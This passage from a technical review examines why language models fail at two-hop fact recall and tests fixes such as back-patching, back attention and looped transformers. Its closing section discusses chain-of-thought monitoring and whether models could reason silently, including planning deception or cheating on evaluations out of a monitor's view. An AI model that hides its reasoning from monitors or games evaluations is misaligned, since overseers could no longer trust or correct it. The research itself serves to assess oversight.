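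Paraselli and colleagues attribute this to slow recognition. In both Gemma and Qwen, back-patching the image tokens from upper layers into the first layer made answers about pictures much more like answers about names. Yet Venhoff and colleagues could decode the entity from the lowest layers of these models using probes. Both results can be true if the entity is present early in a form that a probe can decode but the model cannot easily match with the name in the statement. Patching in tokens from an unrelated picture would help show how much of the effect depends on the entity itself.

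Here again, a model may not use information that can be read from its internal states. Bhutani, Gupta and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring and Predicting Image-Token Repair Boundaries in Vision-Language Models*, blurred pictures until models answered wrongly, then restored the image tokens' original states at different layers. Above a certain layer, which varied by model, restoring them no longer corrected the answer, although probes and the logit lens could still read the relevant information there.

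### Supplying the missing lookup

Venhoff and colleagues then tried to repair the LLaVA models. For each model, they took 100 questions that the backbone had answered correctly from the entity's name but the vision-language model had answered wrongly from the picture. They recorded the outputs of the backbone's lower MLP sublayers at the name and inserted them into the same layers of the vision-language model. These outputs should contain facts about the entity.

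The picture has no token that corresponds to the name, so the researchers needed a rule for where to insert these outputs. Their method, heuristic patching, uses gradients to estimate which position would move the model furthest towards the backbone's answer. They compared it with inserting the same outputs at a random position and with applying back-patching to the image tokens. On average, heuristic patching repaired 35% of the failures, random patching 16% and back-patching 13%.

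The 35% shows that these models can often answer correctly once they receive what the lower layers should have added, but not why that information was missing. An inserted output that already contains "Argentina" could help whether the model recognised the glacier late, represented it in an unfamiliar form or had lost the fact during fine-tuning. The figure is also somewhat inflated, because the rule favoured positions that raised the backbone's answer, which was correct for every question in the test, and because the researchers reported the range of layers that worked best.

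Back-patching moves the model's own image states down, and it helped no more than the random baseline, which inserts the backbone's facts about the right entity in an arbitrary place. This doesn't show that back-patching is ineffective, because the baseline gives the model outside information that could itself help, while back-patching adds none. The three-point difference between them is also well within sampling error, with 300 questions in total.

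The 13% rate is far below Biran and colleagues' repair rates for text, but they searched over pairs of layers for each query. Venhoff and colleagues used one setting per model, so a closer comparison is with Jan and colleagues, who used a fixed pair of layers and had a net gain equal to about 6% of failures. By that standard, 13% isn't surprisingly low, although, unlike the 6%, it doesn't subtract correct answers that the patch would have broken.

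The choice of layers is a more serious difference. In the two 32-layer models, they copied layers 6–16 into layers 1–11, so each state moved down only five layers. If LLaVA-1.5 7B has not finished recognising the pictured entity by layer 16, these states contain a partly recognised entity at best. In the 40-layer LLaVA-1.5 13B, they copied layers 27–37 into layers 13–23. Those states probably did contain the entity, but they were inserted too high to pass through the lowest 12 layers, where the backbone's facts are supposed to be.

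Copying a whole range of layers causes a further problem if all the copied states go into the same run, as the description implies, because each one replaces what its layer has just computed. For example, if the MLP sublayer of layer 5 receives a state representing the glacier and adds "Argentina", the state copied into layer 5 immediately overwrites that addition. In the 32-layer models, normal processing of the image tokens resumes only at layer 12. The lower layers therefore cannot contribute facts about the entity, which is the step that is missing according to the late-resolution account. Inserting a single state from layer 20 or above at layer 1, with no further replacements, would be a much better test.

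Back-patching could still fail in that test if image states change too little from layer to layer. In *Process then Retrieve* (Shanbhag, Mandala and colleagues, 2026), the image tokens of PaliGemma 3B stayed similar through most of its 18 layers, so moving a later state to an earlier layer would replace the state there with a similar one.

### Back-patching on other visual tasks

*Same Task, Different Circuits* reports better results from back-patching. The researchers tested Qwen2-VL 7B, Pixtral 12B and Gemma 3 12B on five tasks, each with matching text and image versions: counting objects, arithmetic, the order of coloured objects, factual recall and judging the mood of a scene. They copied one, three or five neighbouring layers at a time and searched for the best source and target layers. Accuracy on images rose by 4.6 points on average, which closed about a third of the gap with text.

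Factual recall improved least, by 0.3 points in Qwen2-VL, 2.4 in Pixtral and 1.8 in Gemma, or roughly 6 to 13% of each model's gap. By comparison, Pixtral gained 17.8 points at judging mood. The researchers did not restrict factual recall to entities that each model could name, so much of the gap may come from failed recognition, which patching can't fix. Pixtral's gap was 38 points here but only five in Venhoff and colleagues' test, which excluded images the model failed to recognise.

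As a control, they back-patched the text versions too. Text tokens are already in a form suited to the language model, so any gain from back-patching them must come from the extra processing. The gain was larger for images than for text in about 79% of cases, which supports the view that earlier access to text-like states helps. Factual recall was again an exception, as the text control did better for more than half of the layer combinations in Qwen2-VL and Gemma.

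Repeating the patch nearly always lowered accuracy, which kept falling as the researchers added rounds, up to ten. They think each round produces states less like those that arose during training. The decline counts against the idea that image tokens simply need as many layers as possible. But the researchers had chosen the layers that worked best for a single round, and repetition might work better with other layers.

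### Writing the name down first

In the chain-of-thought runs, Venhoff and colleagues prompted models to describe the picture, identify the entity and then answer. In 11 of the 14 models, accuracy rose more for pictures than for names. The gap closed completely in GPT-4o and Gemini 2.0 Flash and almost completely in Pixtral Large, while Pixtral 12B and Qwen2.5-VL 7B did better from pictures than their backbones did from names.

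Chain of thought did little to close the gap in three of the four LLaVA models, although these models should benefit most if they recognise entities too late. The gap stayed at 18 points in LLaVA-MORE, shrank from 17 to 15 in LLaVA-NeXT and grew from 11 to 17 in LLaVA-1.5 7B. In LLaVA-1.5 13B it halved, from 16 to eight. Venhoff and colleagues say that chain of thought often made the 7B model's responses less structured. The models may also have written the wrong name, or fine-tuning may have made them less able to use the right one. Scoring only the responses that named the entity correctly would show whether a gap remains when late recognition can't be the cause.

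For newer models that reason at length before answering, recognition itself is the larger problem. *Find the Clue, Not the Scene* (Min, Kim and colleagues, 2026) tested four such models, including Qwen3.8 27B and Muse Glimmer 30B. On average, 76.3% of their errors on one set of questions came from mistaking the entity for another, and the models answered 84.9% of those questions correctly once given the name. Venhoff and colleagues' test deliberately excludes such errors.

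### How far the results apply to text

Image tokens differ from words in form as well as timing. Venhoff and colleagues compared the adapter's outputs in the three LLaVA models with the backbone's token vectors. The average absolute cosine similarity was 0.06 to 0.08, where 1 means parallel and 0 means perpendicular. They attribute the loss of recall to this misalignment rather than to a shortage of layers alone.

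Krojer and colleagues show that the two forms are more similar than these numbers suggest. They compared image tokens with the hidden states of words in full sentences, rather than the initial vectors of isolated words. Across 15 models and all the layers they studied, they could interpret 68% of image tokens this way. Image tokens in the lowest layers were most similar to text states from the middle layers, roughly 8 to 16.

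This suggests another explanation for the LLaVA results. An image token may enter layer 1 already resembling a word that has been through ten layers, and the lower layers may add few facts to it because they are adapted to newly read names. The entity would then be present early, but in the wrong form for those layers. This is close to the rival hypothesis that Balesni and colleagues proposed for text. However, a token can recognisably mean "building" without identifying a particular building.

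The text experiments involve no adapter that could explain the failures. The same layers process "Imagine" and produce the representation of John Lennon, and in Biran and colleagues' failed queries, Patchscopes could first decode the bridge entity at about layer 9 to 12 of the 32-layer LLaMA models. In LLaVA-1.5 7B, the main transfer of information from image tokens happens at about layer 20. A shortage of layers is therefore a more plausible explanation for failures with images in that model than for most failed text queries.

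One error looks the same with images as with text. When Cohen and colleagues asked for the spouse, parent or child of a pictured person, models often named the pictured person instead, much as LLaMA 2 7B answered "Maria" when asked for the spouse of Mozart's mother. The cause could again be late transfer or a second lookup too weak to outweigh the name.

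## Giving the model a second pass through its layers

If a model fails because John Lennon appears too late in its layers, then running the layers that can look up his spouse again after that point should help. Back-patching does this by hand, and in most experiments the researchers picked the layers after seeing which ones worked. Some designs build the second pass into the model, so they test the same prediction without searching for the right layers for each question.

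### Letting lower layers read higher ones

Yu and colleagues traced many two-hop failures to information that reaches the end of the prompt at about layer 28 of LLaMA 2 7B, too late for most layers to use it. Their remedy, back attention, lets a low layer draw on the hidden states of higher ones. Those states don't exist until the model has run, so the prompt goes through the layers twice:

1. Run the prompt as usual and store every hidden state.
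2. At a chosen low layer, compute for each token a weighted mix of the stored states from that layer and the layers above it.
3. Add the mix to the low layer's input and run the model again.

The mix is

B = softmax(h_s W_Q (h_t W_K)ᵀ / √d′) (h_t W_V) W_O,

where h_s holds the states at the low layer and h_t the stored states from higher up. Training sets the four W matrices, and d′ is the size of the vectors being compared. The softmax compares queries from the low layer with keys from the higher ones, which gives each higher state a weight. The rest of the formula combines the values of the higher states according to those weights. In ordinary attention, h_s and h_t are the same layer's states. Back attention can also move information from one token to another and adds to a state without overwriting it, whereas back-patching does neither.

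Yu and colleagues first trained small transformers from scratch to add two or three numbers below 100. A sum of three numbers resembles a two-hop question because it has an intermediate total. Accuracy was 83.8% for a one-layer transformer, 93.8% for a one-layer transformer with back attention, and 92.5% for a two-layer transformer. The model with back attention has 56.7% as many parameters as the two-layer model, but it uses its one layer twice, so both models process every token with two layer passes. The result shows that a repeated layer can replace a second one. Testing a one-layer model that ran its layer twice without back attention would have shown whether back attention adds anything beyond the repetition.

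They then added a back-attention module at layer 6 of four pretrained models and trained the module on several tasks. The table gives accuracy on Biran and colleagues' two-hop questions and on MultiArith, a set of arithmetic word problems.

| Model | Two-hop, before | Two-hop, after | MultiArith, before | MultiArith, after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3 8B | 11.5% | 47.8% | 21.1% | 88.9% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 8.8% | 42.7% | 30.0% | 86.2% |
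| Llama 3.2 3B | 6.5% | 37.0% | 15.0% | 52.8% |
| Mistral 7B | 8.8% | 40.1% | 26.1% | 47.2% |

Two-hop accuracy more than quadrupled in every model, but these gains mix the effect of the new connection with the effect of training. Only the "after" models had been trained on each task, and Yu and colleagues report no baseline trained on the same data without back attention. Training alone can teach a model what kind of answer to give. In Llama 3 8B, accuracy rose even more on MultiArith, which doesn't require recalling a fact about a bridge entity. Yu and colleagues also don't describe how they separated the two-hop training questions from the test questions, which matters because many questions in that collection share a bridge entity. A fair control would train an ordinary attention module of the same size at layer 6, with access only to that layer's states.

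Another of their experiments comes closer to such a control. They trained back attention on the three-number sums at each layer of LLaMA 7B, with the model's own weights frozen. Accuracy was 67.1% without the module and peaked at 93.2% with the module at layer 6. Accuracy fluctuated when the module was placed below that layer and declined steadily as it was placed higher. Every version had the same training data, so the decline must come from the module's position. The late-resolution account predicts this decline, since a higher insertion leaves fewer layers to use the information. However, a module placed higher also has fewer layers above it to draw on, which could also explain the decline. The test also involved sums, not facts about people.

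For the prompt "Mozart's mother's spouse is", the trained module drew mainly on the states of "mother" in layers 27 to 30 and delivered them to the last token at layer 6. Someone designing a repair by hand for the failure Yu and colleagues had described would choose the same route. But Yu and colleagues show this pattern for only one example, and attention weights don't measure how much the delivered state affected the answer. The module may also do more than correct the timing. By layers 27 to 30, the state of "mother" is close to the output word "Maria", and the module's learned matrices could convert it into a form that lower layers can use.

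### The same weights at every depth

Back attention brings the bridge entity down to the layers that hold the second fact. Sharing parameters instead makes the second fact available in layers above the one where the bridge entity appears. A looped transformer shares parameters by running the same layers repeatedly, starting each run from the hidden states the previous run produced.

In the invented 32-layer model from earlier, only layers 6 to 20 could look up spouses, so the query failed when Lennon formed at layer 21 and reached "is" at layer 22. If the whole stack runs twice, layers 6 to 20 run again as layers 38 to 52, and layer 38 can look up Yoko Ono. In the condition a < c ≤ s, every layer s that holds the second fact also counts as layer s + 32.

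Wang and colleagues gave their 8-layer transformer a second pass by making its last four layers use the same weights as the first four. The standard version never learned to combine facts it had seen only individually. The version with shared weights did learn to, but long after it could combine facts from its two-hop training queries.

The cleanest comparison comes from Kohli, Parthasarathy and colleagues (2026), in *Loop, Think, & Generalize*. They trained a 4-layer block on 40,000 invented facts and 273,600 two-hop questions, then tested it on nearly 2,000 questions made only from facts that had never appeared in a two-hop example. With a single pass, the model failed completely. With two passes, it learned to answer such questions after about 7,000 rounds through the training data, and with four passes, after about 2,000. A standard 8-layer transformer does as much computation as the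 two-pass model and has more weights to store facts in, but its accuracy never rose above zero. The bridge entity was readable in the transformer's hidden states, but the transformer still failed on the second hop.

This is strong evidence for the storage part of the late-resolution account, at least in small models trained on invented facts. Both models have the same number of steps to answer in, so the difference must come from reusing the weights.

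Kohli and colleagues also found that the length of chain a model can follow depends on the number of passes. A model trained with eight passes learned chains of up to 16 facts, and running it for more passes at test time extended this to 24. Depth therefore limits these models on long chains, whereas Csordás and colleagues found no extra use of depth for extra hops in the pretrained models they studied. Adding passes helps only up to a point, after which the models' confidence in the right answer falls.

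Massoli, Padrés Masdemont and colleagues (2026), in *When do stored facts become available in looped transformers?*, examined Kohli and colleagues' models and found that the bridge entities became readable in the order of the chain. Patchscopes readings alone can't show whether a model uses these entities, so the team also tested this in one model by replacing only the part of a hidden state that encoded the current bridge entity. When the replacement came from a chain with a different starting point, the later entities and the final answer changed to match. When it encoded the same entity but came from a question that had reached it through a different relation, the model still gave the original answer in over 99.5% of cases. The model evidently uses the entity itself, regardless of how it was reached.

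Work by Massoli and colleagues also suggests why a model might retrieve a bridge entity late. They trained models on invented biographies and measured how much information about each person's attributes they could decode at each depth. In ordinary single-pass models, half of the final amount was decodable at 65% of the depth when the model had memorised 20,000 people, but only at 92% when it had memorised 100,000. A model that stores more facts for its size thus seems to retrieve each of them later. The timing also depends on training, since nearly all the information was decodable after the first pass when the researchers trained looped models to give the answer after every pass, not just the last one.

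There is less evidence from looped models trained on ordinary text. *Scaling Latent Reasoning via Looped Language Models* (2025) introduced the best-known ones, Ouro 1.4B and 2.6B, which apply their layers four times to every token. The paper also reports tests on small models trained on invented facts. Looped and ordinary models both stored about 2 bits per parameter, so looping did not increase how much they could store. But looped models learned three-hop questions from fewer examples than ordinary models with the same number of parameters. So looping helps models use facts, as the account predicts.

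*Cross-Loop Query Handoff* (2026) tested the two Ouro models on questions such as what colour is in Bob's box, with the facts in the prompt. After the first pass, both could answer nearly every one-hop question, but the smaller model failed on 42% of the two-hop questions and the larger on 35%. Even when a model doesn't have to retrieve facts from its weights, then, one pass is often enough for one lookup and too little for two. (One pass is only a quarter of the computation that these models were trained to use.)

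### A second pass that still fails

Looping does not entirely fix the failure to combine facts, which suggests that the second fact being stored too low is not the only problem. In *DiscoLoop*, Fu, Guo and colleagues (2026) trained a looped transformer on facts about two separate groups of 500 invented entities, but gave it two-hop examples about only one group. After two passes, it correctly answered 71.1% of new questions about the group with two-hop examples and 8.3% of questions about the other.

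Timing and storage can't explain these failures. After the first pass, the model assigned a probability of almost 1 to the correct bridge entity in both groups. The second pass used the same weights, which could recall every individual fact in one pass. But the bridge entity's hidden state differed from the vector that represents the entity when its name is in the prompt. The cosine similarity between the two was only 0.33 for the familiar group and 0.27 for the other, where 1 would mean the same direction.

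To test whether this difference mattered, Fu and colleagues changed the hidden state between the two passes without retraining the model. If h is the state and e is the input vector of the entity that the state most strongly predicts, they replaced h with

(1 − α) h + α Norm(e),

where Norm rescales the vector and α sets how much of it to mix in. At α = 0.1, accuracy on the unfamiliar group rose from 8.3% to 25.9%. At about 0.5, both groups approached 100%.

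This is the best evidence so far for the rival hypothesis of Balesni and colleagues that the bridge entity has the wrong form for the second lookup. The entity and the facts were each available at the same point with and without the change. This result also makes some successful back-patches harder to interpret, because running a state through more layers can change its form as well as make it available earlier.

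Training on more two-hop examples may overcome the mismatch. Kohli and colleagues' plain looped models learned to use unfamiliar facts, but they had about seven two-hop examples per fact that could appear in them, while Fu and colleagues' model had two. Fu and colleagues instead built the conversion into a model called DiscoLoop, which adds the input vectors of its predicted words to the hidden states between passes. On a version of the task written in English, DiscoLoop correctly answered about 95% of questions about unfamiliar entities, while a plain looped model answered almost none. This held both for "Finley's teacher's wife" and for "the wife of the teacher of Finley", the word order that Biran and colleagues used.

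Zhang and Chen (2026), in *Latent Fact Composition under Next-Token Training*, found that the method is sensitive to how the model is trained. They used the same kind of invented facts but wrote them as short sentences. None of the ordinary, looped or DiscoLoop models answered more than 1.2% of the unfamiliar questions. They think DiscoLoop failed because its second pass can copy an answer from its first, so training on single facts no longer exercises the lookup that the second hop needs.

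They designed a family of looped models, called Baton, that keeps the bridge entity's input vector in a separate slot for later tokens to read. When training scored only the final answer, two of the three versions got 98 to 100% of the unfamiliar questions right and stayed near that level. When training scored the prediction of every word, as it does for language models, one of these two versions never learned to answer unfamiliar questions. The other peaked at 50 to 98%, depending on the random starting weights, and finished at 14 to 86%. Its accuracy fell because the second hop stopped working, though it could still recall both facts.

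The version that never learned shows how predicting every word can interfere with learning. It must work out the bridge entity at the token just after the entity's description, but training rewards it for predicting the next word there, the second relation. When Zhang and Chen stopped scoring that one prediction, peak accuracy rose from zero to between 81 and 98%, though it later declined. Ordinary models may face a similar conflict. In "The spouse of the performer of Imagine is", the next word after "Imagine" is "is", so training on this sentence rewards the model for representing Lennon at that point only if doing so helps it predict later words.

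Sharing weights also doesn't guarantee that a model can use facts it learns later. In *Is Grokking Worthwhile?*, He, Zhang and colleagues (2026) took a model with shared weights that had already learned to combine facts and taught it 2,000 new ones. It could use a new fact as the first hop almost immediately, and then completed the second hop with an old fact. When the new fact was the second hop, the model still found the bridge entity but failed to answer. To succeed, it needed either much more training or two-hop examples that used the new facts.

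GPT-J showed the same asymmetry when researchers edited its facts, probably because the edits were in the wrong layers. In He and colleagues' model, the layers that hold the new fact run again after the bridge entity appears, so the position of those layers can't be the reason. The model probably learned to recall the new fact from an entity's name but not from the state that represents the same entity as a bridge. Some failures in ordinary models that look like missing copies of a fact could have this cause instead.

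### Writing the bridge entity down

Chain of thought gives the model another pass through ordinary text. When the model writes "John Lennon", the name goes back in at the first layer, in the form the model learned to use when it learned facts about Lennon. In a looped model, Fu and colleagues had to add a conversion into that form.

Writing out the reasoning fixes both problems, so its success doesn't distinguish between them. Training also favours written reasoning. Balesni and colleagues point out that a model trained on it gets feedback on each step, while a model trained to answer directly gets feedback only on the final answer.

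*Reasoning with Latent Thoughts* (2025) makes the comparison from the other side, arguing that looped models can simulate chain of thought by producing "latent thoughts" in each pass. In its experiments with a 4-layer block repeated up to 12 times, accuracy followed the formula

accuracy = α log D + β,

where D is the total number of layers applied and α and β are constants fitted to each type of task. Each doubling of D therefore adds about the same amount, so further passes give smaller and smaller returns.

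Which method needs less computation depends mostly on the length of the prompt. With a 1,000-token prompt, running every layer twice means processing 1,000 tokens a second time, while writing a ten-token intermediate step adds only ten tokens. With a ten-token prompt, the two methods need about the same amount. But a looped model can process all the prompt's tokens together in each pass, while written tokens must come one after another, so a long chain of thought can take more time even when it needs less computation. Looping also uses more memory. Ouro has to keep separate attention data for each of its four passes while it reads a prompt, though while writing it can keep only the last pass's data with almost no loss of accuracy on grade-school mathematics problems.

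Back attention needs some training and a second pass through most of the model, but it doesn't lengthen the response. Back-patching also needs only one extra pass, but someone has to know the right layers in advance.

For two-hop questions, chain of thought is the most reliable of these methods in current use. GPT-4o used it to answer nearly all the questions in Yang and colleagues' test. The method also works in existing models without changing their weights. Looped models can match this accuracy on invented facts, but their success depends on the training examples and on how they pass the bridge entity from one run to the next. Running more passes than a model was trained for can also lower its accuracy. Ouro 1.4B scored 41% on MMLU, a broad test of knowledge, after one pass, 67% after the four it was trained for, and 64% after eight.

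A drawback of writing out the intermediate step is that the model must commit to one name. If it wrongly writes "Paul McCartney", it will probably go on to name McCartney's spouse. A hidden state can hold several candidates until a later layer selects one. However, a written mistake is visible to anyone reading the reasoning.

### Overseeing models by reading their reasoning

Balesni and colleagues studied two-hop questions partly because written reasoning can be monitored. If a model had to write down its intermediate steps to solve anything complicated, a person or another model could read them and catch a harmful plan before the model carried it out. A model that couldn't combine even two facts silently would be unlikely to plan a complex deception silently, so a firm limit on latent reasoning would make written reasoning dependable evidence of what a model is doing.

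Balesni and colleagues' results don't support such a firm limit, because models did sometimes combine facts silently when one came from their original training or both were in the prompt. They warn that the failures with newly learned facts would have been too reassuring on their own. They also doubt that recalling trivia is a good stand-in for the reasoning that matters most for safety, such as working out how an evaluation is scored in order to cheat on it. The facts needed for that reasoning might be in the prompt, in which case the depth at which a model stores its own facts would not be an obstacle.

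A depth limit would also restrict a model less than it seems to. It limits only the number of steps the model can take in sequence before it writes the next token, so the model can still take any number of steps in parallel. Gemini 3 Pro was right far more often when it had to add two recalled facts than when it had to use one to find the other. Designers can also raise the limit by adding layers or looping them. Kohli and colleagues' small models followed chains of up to 24 facts without writing any of them down, so a monitor that read only their output would have missed all 23 intermediate entities in the longest chains.

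Balesni and colleagues acknowledge that visible reasoning doesn't always show how a model reached its answer. They recommend testing oversight directly, by having models attempt harmful tasks while another model reads their reasoning, instead of using two-hop scores to infer what models need to write down.
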